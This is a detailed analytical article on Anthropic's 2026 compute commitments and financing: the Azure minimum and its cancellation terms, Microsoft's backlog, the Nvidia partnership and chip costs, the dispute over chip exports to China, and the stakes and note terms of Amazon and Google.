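Anthropic had to describe its largest spending commitments in the prospectus for its stock market listing. In the version it filed on 2 November 2026, it listed a commitment to spend at least $44.9 billion on Azure capacity, as Sean reported. Anthropic and Microsoft signed and announced the agreement in November 2025, but the minimum covers November 2026 to June 2033.

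That period is 80 months long, counting the first and last months in full. The yearly average is therefore:

- $44.9 billion ÷ 80 months ≈ $561 million a month
- $561 million × 12 ≈ $6.7 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion a quarter

The average Azure payment would have been about 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and 17% of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure. The whole commitment equalled about eight months of revenue at that quarter's rate, while the original $30 billion purchase equalled more than four years of revenue at the rate when the companies announced it.

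The average of $561 million a month probably overstates the early payments, because Microsoft delivers the capacity in blocks ("tranches" in the contract) and Anthropic pays as they arrive. If Microsoft delivers the blocks over several years, the monthly bills will start below the average and later rise above it.

The companies never publicly specified what Anthropic had to use the capacity for, but it probably covers more than inference, the computing that a finished model needs to answer customers. *Anthropic's Claude becomes the first leading language model available from all three*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the $30 billion as a purchase of inference. However, Amodei said in the launch video that Anthropic would also train models on Azure, and Anthropic's announcement referred only to "compute capacity".

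### When Anthropic can cancel

Anthropic can cancel the whole contract only if Microsoft breaches it, but it can also cancel individual tranches that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

Suppose one tranche accounts for $5 billion of the minimum. If Microsoft fails to deliver it on time, Anthropic can cancel that tranche but must still pay for the others. The cancellation would presumably lower the minimum to $39.9 billion. If Microsoft delivers on time but Anthropic no longer needs the capacity because demand for Claude has fallen, Anthropic still owes the $5 billion.

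Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon contain a "true-up", under which Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Sean mentions no true-up in the Microsoft contract. That contract's minimum may be the combined price of the tranches, which would explain why Anthropic can cancel them one at a time.

The right to cancel is worth less when computing capacity is scarce, because a customer that cancels has to find a replacement. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent $34.9 billion of capacity from Lambda, a smaller cloud company, and either side could withdraw if Lambda failed to secure a site by a set date. Lambda missed the date, but Anthropic said in November that it didn't intend to cancel, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026), a Russian news report.

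Anthropic also disclosed that short-term computing contracts cost it much more than long-term ones and could reduce its near-term profit margins, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Microsoft delivered a tranche of capacity a few months late, Anthropic would probably do better to wait, perhaps renting expensive short-term capacity in the meantime, than to cancel and wait for capacity from another provider.

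### Why the commitment grew from $30 billion

The $44.9 billion minimum is about 50% larger than the purchase the companies announced. It was out of date within eight days, because Anthropic reported more Azure capacity in a new version of the prospectus on 10 November.

| Date | Azure commitment | Yearly average, November 2026 to June 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | $30 billion, plus an unpriced amount of capacity up to one gigawatt | $4.5 billion, if it covered the same period |
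| 2 November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 10 November 2026 | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | $7.1 billion to $7.4 billion |

ServerNews gives the latest commitment as a range, while 东方财富网 gives only the upper figure of $49.2 billion. That figure is the earlier minimum plus $4.3 billion. Neither report explains the range, but it may mean that part of the new spending depends on how much capacity Microsoft delivers, or when.

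None of the published accounts explains how the minimum rose from $30 billion to $44.9 billion. Anthropic may have later ordered some of the extra gigawatt mentioned in the announcement. That would have raised the minimum under the same November 2025 agreement, consistent with how the prospectus lists it. The extra $14.9 billion would probably have paid for only part of a gigawatt, since Anthropic's October 2025 deal with Google cost tens of billions of dollars for somewhat more than one gigawatt.

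The companies could also have amended the contract to add capacity that they hadn't planned in 2025. Anthropic's commitments were still growing between versions of its prospectus that autumn. Kahn counted at least $389.9 billion promised to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft in the version published on 26 October. The figures for the same four suppliers a week later add up to $396.7 billion, which is $6.8 billion more. Some of that increase may be Google's, since Anthropic and Google were amending their own contract through October. But even if it was all Microsoft's, the Azure minimum would already have been about $38.1 billion in the October version, $8 billion more than the companies had announced.

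A difference in counting is a weaker explanation. The $30 billion could have been rounded or left out some services that the prospectus includes. But the most obvious difference is that the $44.9 billion covers only spending from November 2026 onwards. If the original $30 billion included any of Anthropic's first-year Azure spending, the real increase was larger than $14.9 billion.

Anthropic ordered more capacity in November 2026 and had most likely already ordered more between the announcement and then, since its sales were growing fast and the original deal allowed for additional orders. The totals don't show whether the companies counted any earlier orders toward the promised gigawatt or as new capacity.

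### The effect on Microsoft's backlog

Microsoft's backlog, which it calls "commercial remaining performance obligations", is revenue that business customers have committed to under contract but that Microsoft hasn't yet earned. According to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), the backlog was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% in a year. That implies about $391 billion in September 2025, shortly before Microsoft's new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

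By the end of December 2025, it had jumped to $625 billion, an increase of about $234 billion in three months. Microsoft attributed the surge in new contracts partly to the commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the backlog but gave no such percentage for Anthropic. A rough estimate is still possible, assuming that Microsoft counted the whole $30 billion:

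- OpenAI's part: 45% of $625 billion ≈ $281 billion
- all other customers: $625 billion − $281 billion ≈ $344 billion
- Anthropic's part: $30 billion, or 4.8% of the total and 8.7% of the part that wasn't OpenAI's

Microsoft's backlog increased by $234 billion, less than the combined value of OpenAI's $250 billion order and Anthropic's $30 billion order, because the backlog also shrinks as Microsoft delivers services that customers ordered earlier.

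Anthropic's order added noticeably to Microsoft's backlog, but OpenAI's explains most of the jump. Microsoft also stood to lose more if OpenAI failed to honour its contract, since OpenAI accounted for nearly half of the backlog at the end of 2025 and Anthropic for about a twentieth.

The backlog grew much more slowly after that, by $52 billion in the nine months to September 2026. If Microsoft had counted Anthropic's full $44.9 billion by then, Anthropic's share would have risen to about 6.6% of the total, and its extra $14.9 billion would have equalled more than a quarter of the nine-month increase. But some of the extra capacity probably came from contract changes in October, too late for the September figure, and the $4.3 billion that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November was probably added even later.

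### Why the backlog is not yet revenue

When Anthropic signed the contract, Microsoft could add the promised amount to its backlog, but it had not yet earned any revenue or received any payment for the capacity. Before it can record revenue, Microsoft has to install the chips in a data centre, connect the power and hand over the capacity. It records the revenue as it provides the service, and the backlog falls by the same amount. At the average rate, Microsoft would record about $561 million of Anthropic's minimum commitment as revenue each month, and would take until June 2033 to record all of it.

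This explains how a contract can add a lot to the backlog and almost nothing to sales for a year. Microsoft could count Anthropic's $30 billion in its backlog in December 2025, but the period for the minimum didn't begin until November 2026. Even then, the effect on Azure is modest. Azure brought in $33.2 billion from July to September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), and Anthropic's average of $1.7 billion a quarter is about 5% of that.

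Backlog is also revenue before costs. Microsoft has to buy or rent the chips and pay for electricity and buildings out of the same $44.9 billion, so the contract's size does not show how much profit Microsoft will make from it.

Anthropic must also be able to pay. Its position looks fragile when its commitments to suppliers are compared with its customers' commitments to it. Kahn found that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations in June 2026, less than a quarter of the Azure minimum alone. Anthropic was trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses lower rates in exchange for multi-year contracts that they couldn't cancel.

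But by Sean's count, Anthropic had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit before it sold shares to the public, more than three times the Azure minimum. That makes a missed payment in the first few years unlikely, though it doesn't guarantee the last payment in 2033, because other suppliers also have claims on the money. In late 2026, delivery was the more immediate uncertainty.

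### Late deliveries

Microsoft rents some of the computing capacity it sells from specialist companies that run data centres full of Nvidia's GPUs. On 28 October 2026, a few days before the period for Anthropic's minimum began, Microsoft disclosed that some of this rented capacity was late.

According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood told investors that some GPU contracts had slipped into the second half of the company's financial year (January to June 2027). Microsoft also cut its forecast for capital spending in 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion.

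Microsoft's capital spending from July to September was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, according to Bishop. The delay is a better explanation for the shortfall than an expectation of lower demand, because Microsoft expected spending to speed up again as the late capacity arrived, and Azure's revenue had grown by 48% in a year.

The delays also affected suppliers' plans. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. One such company, IREN, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI cloud revenue into 2027.

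Microsoft didn't identify the customers who would have to wait, and nothing in these reports connects the late GPUs to Anthropic's contract. Microsoft could have intended the GPUs for OpenAI, for other Azure customers or for its own products. Anthropic's order for another $4.3 billion of capacity, disclosed less than two weeks later, suggests that Anthropic still trusted Microsoft to deliver. This evidence is weak because the new order may be for capacity that Microsoft planned to deliver much later.

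The delay does show why the cancellation terms matter. If any of the late GPUs belonged to one of Anthropic's tranches, Anthropic might have gained the right to cancel that tranche, depending on the delivery date in the contract. Part of Microsoft's firm $44.9 billion would then have become cancellable without any decision by Anthropic.

Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reported. Microsoft has its own AI products to run and a much larger order from OpenAI to fill, so it may have to decide who gets scarce chips first. The right to cancel would spare Anthropic from paying for capacity it didn't receive, but wouldn't give it higher priority.

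### What Anthropic used before the minimum began

Anthropic was already using at least some of Microsoft's hardware to serve Claude four months before the minimum started in November 2026. On 29 June, it announced that Claude was generally available on Azure, meaning that it had left its trial stage and ordinary customers could buy it, and that it was running on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure*).

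How much Anthropic used in those months is unclear. Whatever it paid probably doesn't count towards the $44.9 billion, since the period for that minimum hadn't begun. The late start may have given Microsoft time to build or rent enough capacity, while Anthropic began with smaller amounts and no large commitment.

Microsoft also designs its own AI chip, Maia, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic uses it. Forlini lists the chips named in the prospectus as Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic has built software that divides its work among these chips, so it could presumably add Maia later. A small trial might be too minor to mention in a prospectus. But if Anthropic had been running much of its work on Maia in late 2026, it would have had little reason to leave the chip out of a description meant to show investors that it didn't depend on any one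 supplier.

Unlike Amazon and Google, Microsoft has to buy or rent Nvidia's GPUs to serve Claude on its cloud. So part of what Anthropic pays Microsoft goes to Nvidia, the other investor in the November 2025 deal.

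## Nvidia's chips and the engineering partnership

Besides giving Nvidia shares, the November 2025 agreement committed Anthropic to using up to one gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. The two companies also agreed to adapt their products to each other. Each system combines general-purpose processors (Grace or Vera) with the GPUs that do most of the computing for AI (Blackwell or Rubin). In the most common Grace Blackwell version, fast connections let the 72 GPUs in a rack work almost like one machine, which helps with models too large for a single GPU.

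### What the engineers do

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus instructions for multiplying them in the right order. The weights are the same on any chip, but the instructions run much faster when they fit the hardware well.

To tune Claude for Nvidia's GPUs, engineers write kernels, which are small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A good kernel keeps the GPU calculating while the next data arrives from memory. Engineers also decide how to split the model across many GPUs so that the GPUs spend little time waiting for each other. Storing some numbers with fewer digits speeds up the work but can make Claude's answers worse, so engineers who do this have to test the results.

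Anthropic said the partnership also covers "optimizing future NVIDIA architectures for Anthropic workloads". For example, if Claude's GPUs spend more time waiting for memory than calculating, Nvidia could give a later chip faster memory instead of more computing power. This half of the work is slower because chips take years to design. Anthropic probably had little influence on Vera Rubin, which was due within a year of the announcement.

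The companies' stated goals include better total cost of ownership (TCO), which is everything a system costs over its working life, including the purchase price, electricity, cooling, the building and repairs. Dividing TCO by the work the system does gives the cost of, for example, a million words of Claude's output. A chip that costs twice as much to own but does three times the work therefore lowers the cost per word.

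Nvidia had good reason to care about this measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Google's seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less to own per hour than a Grace Blackwell GPU with similar rated speed. The Nvidia GPU would need to do about 1.8 times as much useful work per hour as the TPU (1 ÷ 0.56) to match its cost for the same work. Tuning can close part of the gap, since few programs reach a chip's rated speed. But the 44% compares owners' costs, and Anthropic mostly rents, so the difference in what it pays also depends on each cloud company's profit margin.

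### Who pays Nvidia

Microsoft supplies the systems in Azure and Anthropic leases the capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Microsoft to invest up to $15B in Anthropic* (2025).

Nvidia gets its money when Microsoft or one of its suppliers buys the systems, while Microsoft collects rent from Anthropic for years. If Anthropic stopped paying in 2030, Microsoft would have to find another customer for the capacity. Nvidia would keep the revenue from the original sale, though its Anthropic shares would presumably fall in value.

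The SpaceX deal works similarly, because SpaceX owns the Nvidia GPUs that Anthropic uses there, as Forlini reported. Anthropic also rented Nvidia GPUs from Amazon and Google in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia's revenue from Anthropic is hard to measure. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which uses the same phrase to describe itself. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Nvidia had named Anthropic only in its quarterly report of November 2025.

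### What a gigawatt costs

On earnings calls in 2025, Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. He put Nvidia's part at about $35 billion in August, and in November at about $30 billion for Grace Blackwell and more for Vera Rubin. These are a seller's estimates, but they suggest that more than half the cost goes to Nvidia. A full gigawatt for Anthropic would bring Nvidia at least $30 billion in sales, three times the maximum it had pledged to invest.

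Anthropic pays rent rather than the cost of building. Its yearly rent per gigawatt can be estimated from Epoch AI's figures for 2025 rental prices and the power each GPU draws. Two later Anthropic deals can be compared with that estimate. Anthropic agreed to pay $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin capacity in Norway, according to Forkast. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the price of the Colossus deal with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month for more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 GPUs.

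| Capacity | Calculation | Rent for one gigawatt for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grace Blackwell at 2025 prices | 1 gigawatt ÷ 2,090 watts ≈ 478,000 GPUs; × $3.30 an hour × 8,760 hours | $13.8 billion |
| Vera Rubin in Norway | $10 billion ÷ 6 years ÷ 0.133 gigawatts | $12.5 billion |
| SpaceX's Colossus | $1.25 billion × 12 months ÷ 0.3 gigawatts | Up to $50 billion |

The first two results are close, and at those rents a data centre's owner would take about four years to recover the building cost, not counting electricity and staff. The Colossus figure is far higher. Anthropic may have paid a premium for capacity that it could use quickly and cancel at short notice, or the monthly fee may cover more capacity than PitchBook lists.

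If a gigawatt rents for $12.5 billion to $13.8 billion a year, Anthropic's Azure minimum of $6.7 billion a year would cover about half a gigawatt. This supports the reading that the original $30 billion purchase didn't include the whole gigawatt in the announcement. To run a full gigawatt on Azure until 2033, Anthropic would have to spend much more than its current minimum.

### Why Anthropic uses three families of chips

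Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It said in April 2026 that this lets it "match workloads to the chips best suited for them". Most developers choose one main family of chips because supporting several is expensive.

The main difficulty in moving Claude from one chip family to another is adapting the software, since the weights themselves are easy to copy. Kernels written in Nvidia's CUDA don't run on a TPU or a Trainium chip, so engineers have to rewrite them with Google's or Amazon's tools. They also have to split the model across the chips differently, because the chips vary in memory and in how they connect to each other.

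Then they have to check that Claude answers just as well. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and these small differences can change which word the model produces next and therefore the rest of the answer. They have to repeat much of this work for each new model or generation of chips.

The software that assigns jobs to the different chips also took "years of significant investment" to build, according to the prospectus, which Forlini quotes.

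In return, Anthropic gains bargaining power, because it can credibly threaten to move work to TPUs if Nvidia's GPU prices rise. Some evidence suggests that this leverage, or simply the lower cost of Google's and Amazon's chips, saves it money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 68% as much computing power at the end of 2025 as OpenAI, which relies mainly on Nvidia. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. But this compares a full year's spending with year-end capacity, so Anthropic's spending could also look low because much of its capacity arrived late in the year. Differences in accounting could also explain some of the gap.

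The other benefit is a more secure supply. When Nvidia's systems are sold out or late, Anthropic can look for TPUs or Trainium chips, and it can rent from more companies. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the main chips for all three families, so a serious problem there would affect them all.

Anthropic has since added a fourth family of chips, from AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in GPUs. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions* reports an agreement, similar to Nvidia's, for up to two gigawatts of AMD's GPUs from 2027, with AMD investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic as the companies reach certain milestones.

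### How the capacity divides

Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of its computing capacity by chip. The best estimate is from Epoch AI, which used a total of about 1.4 gigawatts for the end of 2025. It attributed roughly half of this to Trainium2 chips, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%, and didn't try to divide the rest between TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. The total comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor with a reason to make Anthropic look small, wrote for its own investors. The Trainium share is less doubtful, because Epoch AI based it on the size of the Amazon sites built for Anthropic.

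In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts per chip, that is almost 0.9 gigawatts. Anthropic also expected "nearly 1GW total" of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of the year, but did not make clear whether this included the chips it already had.

Trainium's share has probably fallen since then. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic's total as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Trainium would make up about a fifth of a 5-gigawatt total if the "nearly 1GW" included existing chips, and closer to two fifths if it didn't. The remaining three to four gigawatts would be mostly TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, in unknown proportions.

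The contracts are only a rough guide to those proportions. Sean lists minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Counting only the Microsoft minimum as Nvidia spending could understate Nvidia's share, because Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia GPUs, and the list leaves out SpaceX, where Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia hardware. Adding that to the Microsoft minimum gives $165.4 billion, more than the minimum for either Google or Amazon, though Anthropic can cancel most of the SpaceX spending.

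The November 2025 commitment of one gigawatt equaled about 70% of Anthropic's total computing capacity at the end of that year. It would be a fifth of the total if Anthropic grew to 5 gigawatts, and less than 7% at 15 gigawatts.

### The dispute over chip exports to China

Anthropic and Nvidia were already arguing in public about US export controls, which limit the AI chips companies can sell to China. In a spring 2025 briefing note, Anthropic called for stricter limits and tougher action against smugglers. It wrote that keeping America's lead in computing through export controls was "essential for national security and economic prosperity", TechSpot reported. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" smuggled in "baby bumps" or "alongside live lobsters", according to Fortune.

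Both stories had a basis in fact. TechSpot describes a 2023 case in which Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people with 70 high-end display cards and 617 pounds of lobsters, and another in which a woman hid 202 Intel processors under a false pregnant belly. Nvidia was right that nobody moves a data centre rack this way, and the second case didn't involve its products. But these small-scale cases couldn't show how much smuggling went on by other routes.

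Anthropic continued to publicly oppose chip sales to China after Nvidia's November pledge. In January 2026, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but older GPU, to Chinese buyers, Amodei criticized the plan at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "I think this is crazy," he told Bloomberg. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." About three weeks later, Anthropic announced its Series G round, which included part of Nvidia's investment.

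Huang's position didn't change either. He argues that a ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, and that Chinese buyers who can get American chips will come to depend on them. Shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad", he said on a 2025 earnings call quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In a December 2026 statement to Congress, he accepted some limits for national security but wrote that within them "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win". That week, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that Amodei still opposed selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

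Each company's argument also suits its business. Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, five times Nvidia's maximum pledge to Anthropic, so Nvidia had little reason to give up China to please one customer. Export controls help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors, and they might leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic's use of several chip families probably also made it easier for the company to criticise Nvidia.

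Recent evidence on smuggling strengthens Anthropic's position. Huang acknowledged in December 2026 that some chips had reached China (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates the amount at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, slightly more than Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025. This supports the case for better enforcement, but it doesn't settle the larger disagreement over whether the US should allow legal sales.

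Nvidia briefly changed course on those sales, for reasons with no obvious connection to Anthropic. Huang resigned in November 2026 during a scandal over his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer. Senators later questioned him about the relationship and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In the 11 days before the board reinstated him, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" H200s to China, as ABC News reported.

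The quarrel didn't end the financial relationship. At an investor conference in March 2026, Huang said that Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be its last in the two companies, because both were expected to go public. A month later he told Dwarkesh Patel that he regretted not having backed AI developers sooner. By mid-September Nvidia was in talks to buy more Anthropic stock. By early October Huang had also challenged Amodei's warnings about the dangers of AI at a White House meeting, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia committed another $10 billion at the November listing.

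## Amazon and Alphabet as continuing backers

Amazon and Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, had both been investing in Anthropic since 2023. The November 2025 agreement made Anthropic less dependent on either company, but both then committed far more. They had put in roughly $51 billion by the time of Anthropic's stock market listing, only about $11 billion of it before 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

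### Amazon's convertible notes

Amazon first invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, buying $8 billion of them between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025 (Amazon, 2026). It converted some of them into non-voting preferred stock in early 2025 and again in early 2026. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued the stock and the remaining notes at a combined $74.2 billion.

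The notes gained so much because they convert at prices fixed years earlier. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of roughly $2.09 and $5.05 per share for the notes Amazon bought in those first two years. The lower price presumably applies to the older notes.

Amazon still held notes with a principal of $6.2 billion when Anthropic went public. The notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, an average of $3.37 per share, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If $2.09 and $5.05 were the only conversion prices, about $2.2 billion of the principal would convert at the lower price and $4.0 billion at the higher. There may be others, since Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the contracts it published, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn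 chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

A higher listing price benefits Amazon as a noteholder, but it means fewer shares for investors who committed a fixed sum before the price was set. Seven suppliers, including Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy $26 billion of stock at the listing price. That price was $83 instead of the expected $74, so their money bought 38 million fewer shares, while Amazon's notes became worth about $16.6 billion more.

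### What the early prices were worth

Anthropic replaced each old share with ten new ones on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The $83 listing price is for new shares, so the conversion prices can be compared with it only if they are also stated per new share.

The reported conversion prices also already reflect the share split. The pre-split shares that Forge lists at $20.93 in several funding rounds probably came from notes with the same terms, since a tenth of $20.93 is $2.09. Cape Fear Advisors' average of $3.37, which falls between the two reported prices, also uses the post-split share count. The Series G price needs adjusting from $259.14 to $25.91, and the Series H price from the $589.01 listed by Forge to $58.90.

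On that basis, $100 million invested at each price would have bought the following:

| Investment | Price per new share | Shares for $100 million | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cheaper notes | $2.09 | 47.8 million | $3.97 billion |
| Amazon's other notes | $5.05 | 19.8 million | $1.64 billion |
| Series G stock | $25.91 | 3.9 million | $320 million |
| Series H stock | $58.90 | 1.7 million | $141 million |
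| Stock at the listing | $83.00 | 1.2 million | $100 million |

Amazon's investment in the cheaper notes grew about 40-fold. Comparing the old price of $20.93 with $83 gives only a fourfold gain.

Amazon's own holdings show how much the early price mattered. If all its notes convert, it will have about 3.48 billion shares. It also bought $10 billion of preferred stock in 2026, half at the Series G price and half at the Series H price, which accounts for only about 280 million of them:

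- Series G stock: $5 billion ÷ $25.91 ≈ 193 million shares
- Series H stock: $5 billion ÷ $58.90 ≈ 85 million shares
- from the notes: 3.48 billion − 0.28 billion ≈ 3.2 billion shares

More than 90% of Amazon's shares in Anthropic came from the $8 billion it lent the company. At the Series G price, Microsoft and Nvidia's full $15 billion would have bought about 580 million shares, less than a fifth of the number Amazon received for about half the money.

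Amazon also took a greater risk than later investors. Anthropic was a young company with little revenue in 2023, and a lender may recover very little if a start-up fails. By February 2026 Anthropic had run-rate revenue of $14 billion, and investors had to pay a higher price for a stake.

### The cap on Amazon's stake

Amazon can't convert all its notes at once, because its contract stops further conversion when its stake reaches 12% of Anthropic. Amazon could have waived this cap for the listing but chose not to, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Notes covering about 293 million shares converted at that point. Notes covering another 1.55 billion shares became "rollover notes", which can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that haven't converted by maturity.

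Amazon nevertheless held 14.6% of the shares after the listing, probably because the contract measures the cap against more shares than the 13.2 billion then outstanding. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, and Anthropic's count reaches 18.1 billion when it includes employees' stock options, Amazon's own notes and other shares it may have to issue. If so, Amazon gets more room under the cap when Anthropic issues shares or Amazon sells some.

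The cap delays Amazon's ownership but does the company little harm. Its rollover notes will gain value with the share price, and Amazon keeps a lender's right to repayment until they convert. A smaller stake may also attract less attention from competition authorities.

Google accepted a similar limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that any part of Google's purchase at the listing that took it above a certain ownership threshold would have gone into a rollover note. Google received the full number of shares, so it evidently stayed below the threshold.

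### Google's early stake

Google invested $300 million in 2023 for about 10% of Anthropic, which implies a valuation of about $3 billion. Later commitments raised the stake to roughly 14% and Google's total investment to more than $3 billion, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university publication citing CNBC. Fortune valued the stake at about $135 billion in June 2026, after the Series H round.

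Google's holding also came partly from convertible notes, according to Technopolis News. Less is publicly known about the prices of Google's notes than about those of Amazon's. Google spent less than half as much as Amazon before 2026 but also ended up with a large share of Anthropic, because it bought when the company was small.

### The April 2026 investments

Amazon and Google announced new investments within days of each other in April 2026, five months after the Microsoft and Nvidia pledge. Both came with more computing capacity for Anthropic.

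| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate investment | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Possible further investment | Up to $20 billion | Up to $30 billion |
| Condition for the further money | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Anthropic meets revenue targets |
| Capacity in the related supply deal | Up to 5 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts |

Anthropic badly needed the capacity. When it announced the Amazon deal, the company said that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that growth in consumer use had made Claude less reliable at busy times. OpenAI, its main rival, was using the shortage against it. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just told its shareholders that it had far better access to computing and expected to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030.

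This may explain why both companies made their immediate investments at a valuation of only $350 billion, the pre-money valuation of the February round. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that other investors had since offered to buy in at more than $800 billion. Five weeks later, Series H priced the shares at 2.27 times what Amazon and Google had paid, making their $15 billion investment worth about $34 billion.

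The $19 billion difference came at the expense of Anthropic's other shareholders, who gave up a larger part of the company than they would have at the market price. Anthropic may have offered cheap shares in return for scarce capacity. Alternatively, the parties may have settled the price before the higher offers came in, which would mean the discount owed less to Amazon and Google's bargaining power. Google signed its agreement in March, soon after Series G. Either way, Amazon and Google got a much better deal than the Series H investors, while Microsoft and Nvidia seem to have paid about the same as the financial investors in Series G.

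### When the rest of the money becomes available

According to Amazon's quarterly report, none of its further $20 billion was available to Anthropic at first. Amazon has to make more of the money available as it delivers computing capacity, and Anthropic can then decide whether to take it. Amazon publicly described this condition as "certain commercial milestones", which could be mistaken for a test of Anthropic's sales. Amazon would receive convertible notes for any money Anthropic drew before a stock market listing, and common stock for any it drew afterwards.

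Amazon's money therefore becomes available at about the time Anthropic has to start paying for the capacity. If Amazon delivers late, Anthropic waits for both the computers and the money, but it doesn't yet have to pay for the computers. The contract directly links Amazon's investment to its deliveries, and the public documents on the Microsoft and Nvidia deal don't show a similar link.

Amazon could also choose to invest up to $5 billion of the $20 billion in a later funding round. It did so in Series H, leaving $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic can draw on that $15 billion for 30 months after the listing, until about May 2029.

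Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google's further investment depends on Anthropic's performance. The published contract ties the money to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. Google is therefore better protected than Amazon against backing a failing company. But the money is a poor safety net for Anthropic, because it would be hardest to get when sales were weak.

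Google seems to have invested much of the $30 billion already. Lichtenberg puts its total investment before the listing at about $23 billion. Subtracting the early $3 billion and the $10 billion from April leaves about $10 billion, which matches the amount that cloud companies other than Amazon put into the Series H round.

Google then used an option in the March agreement to buy another $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering. Anthropic confirmed that the sale closed on 20 November. EconoTimes notes that such purchases reduce the amount still available under the linked financing. By this count, Google had about $10 billion left to provide.

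Amazon and Google's new investments since the end of 2025 total about $40 billion, more than two and a half times the maximum that Microsoft and Nvidia pledged in November 2025. It is unclear whether the pledge prompted them. Anthropic's sales had more than tripled in under four months, which was reason enough for Amazon and Google to invest more, with or without new rivals.

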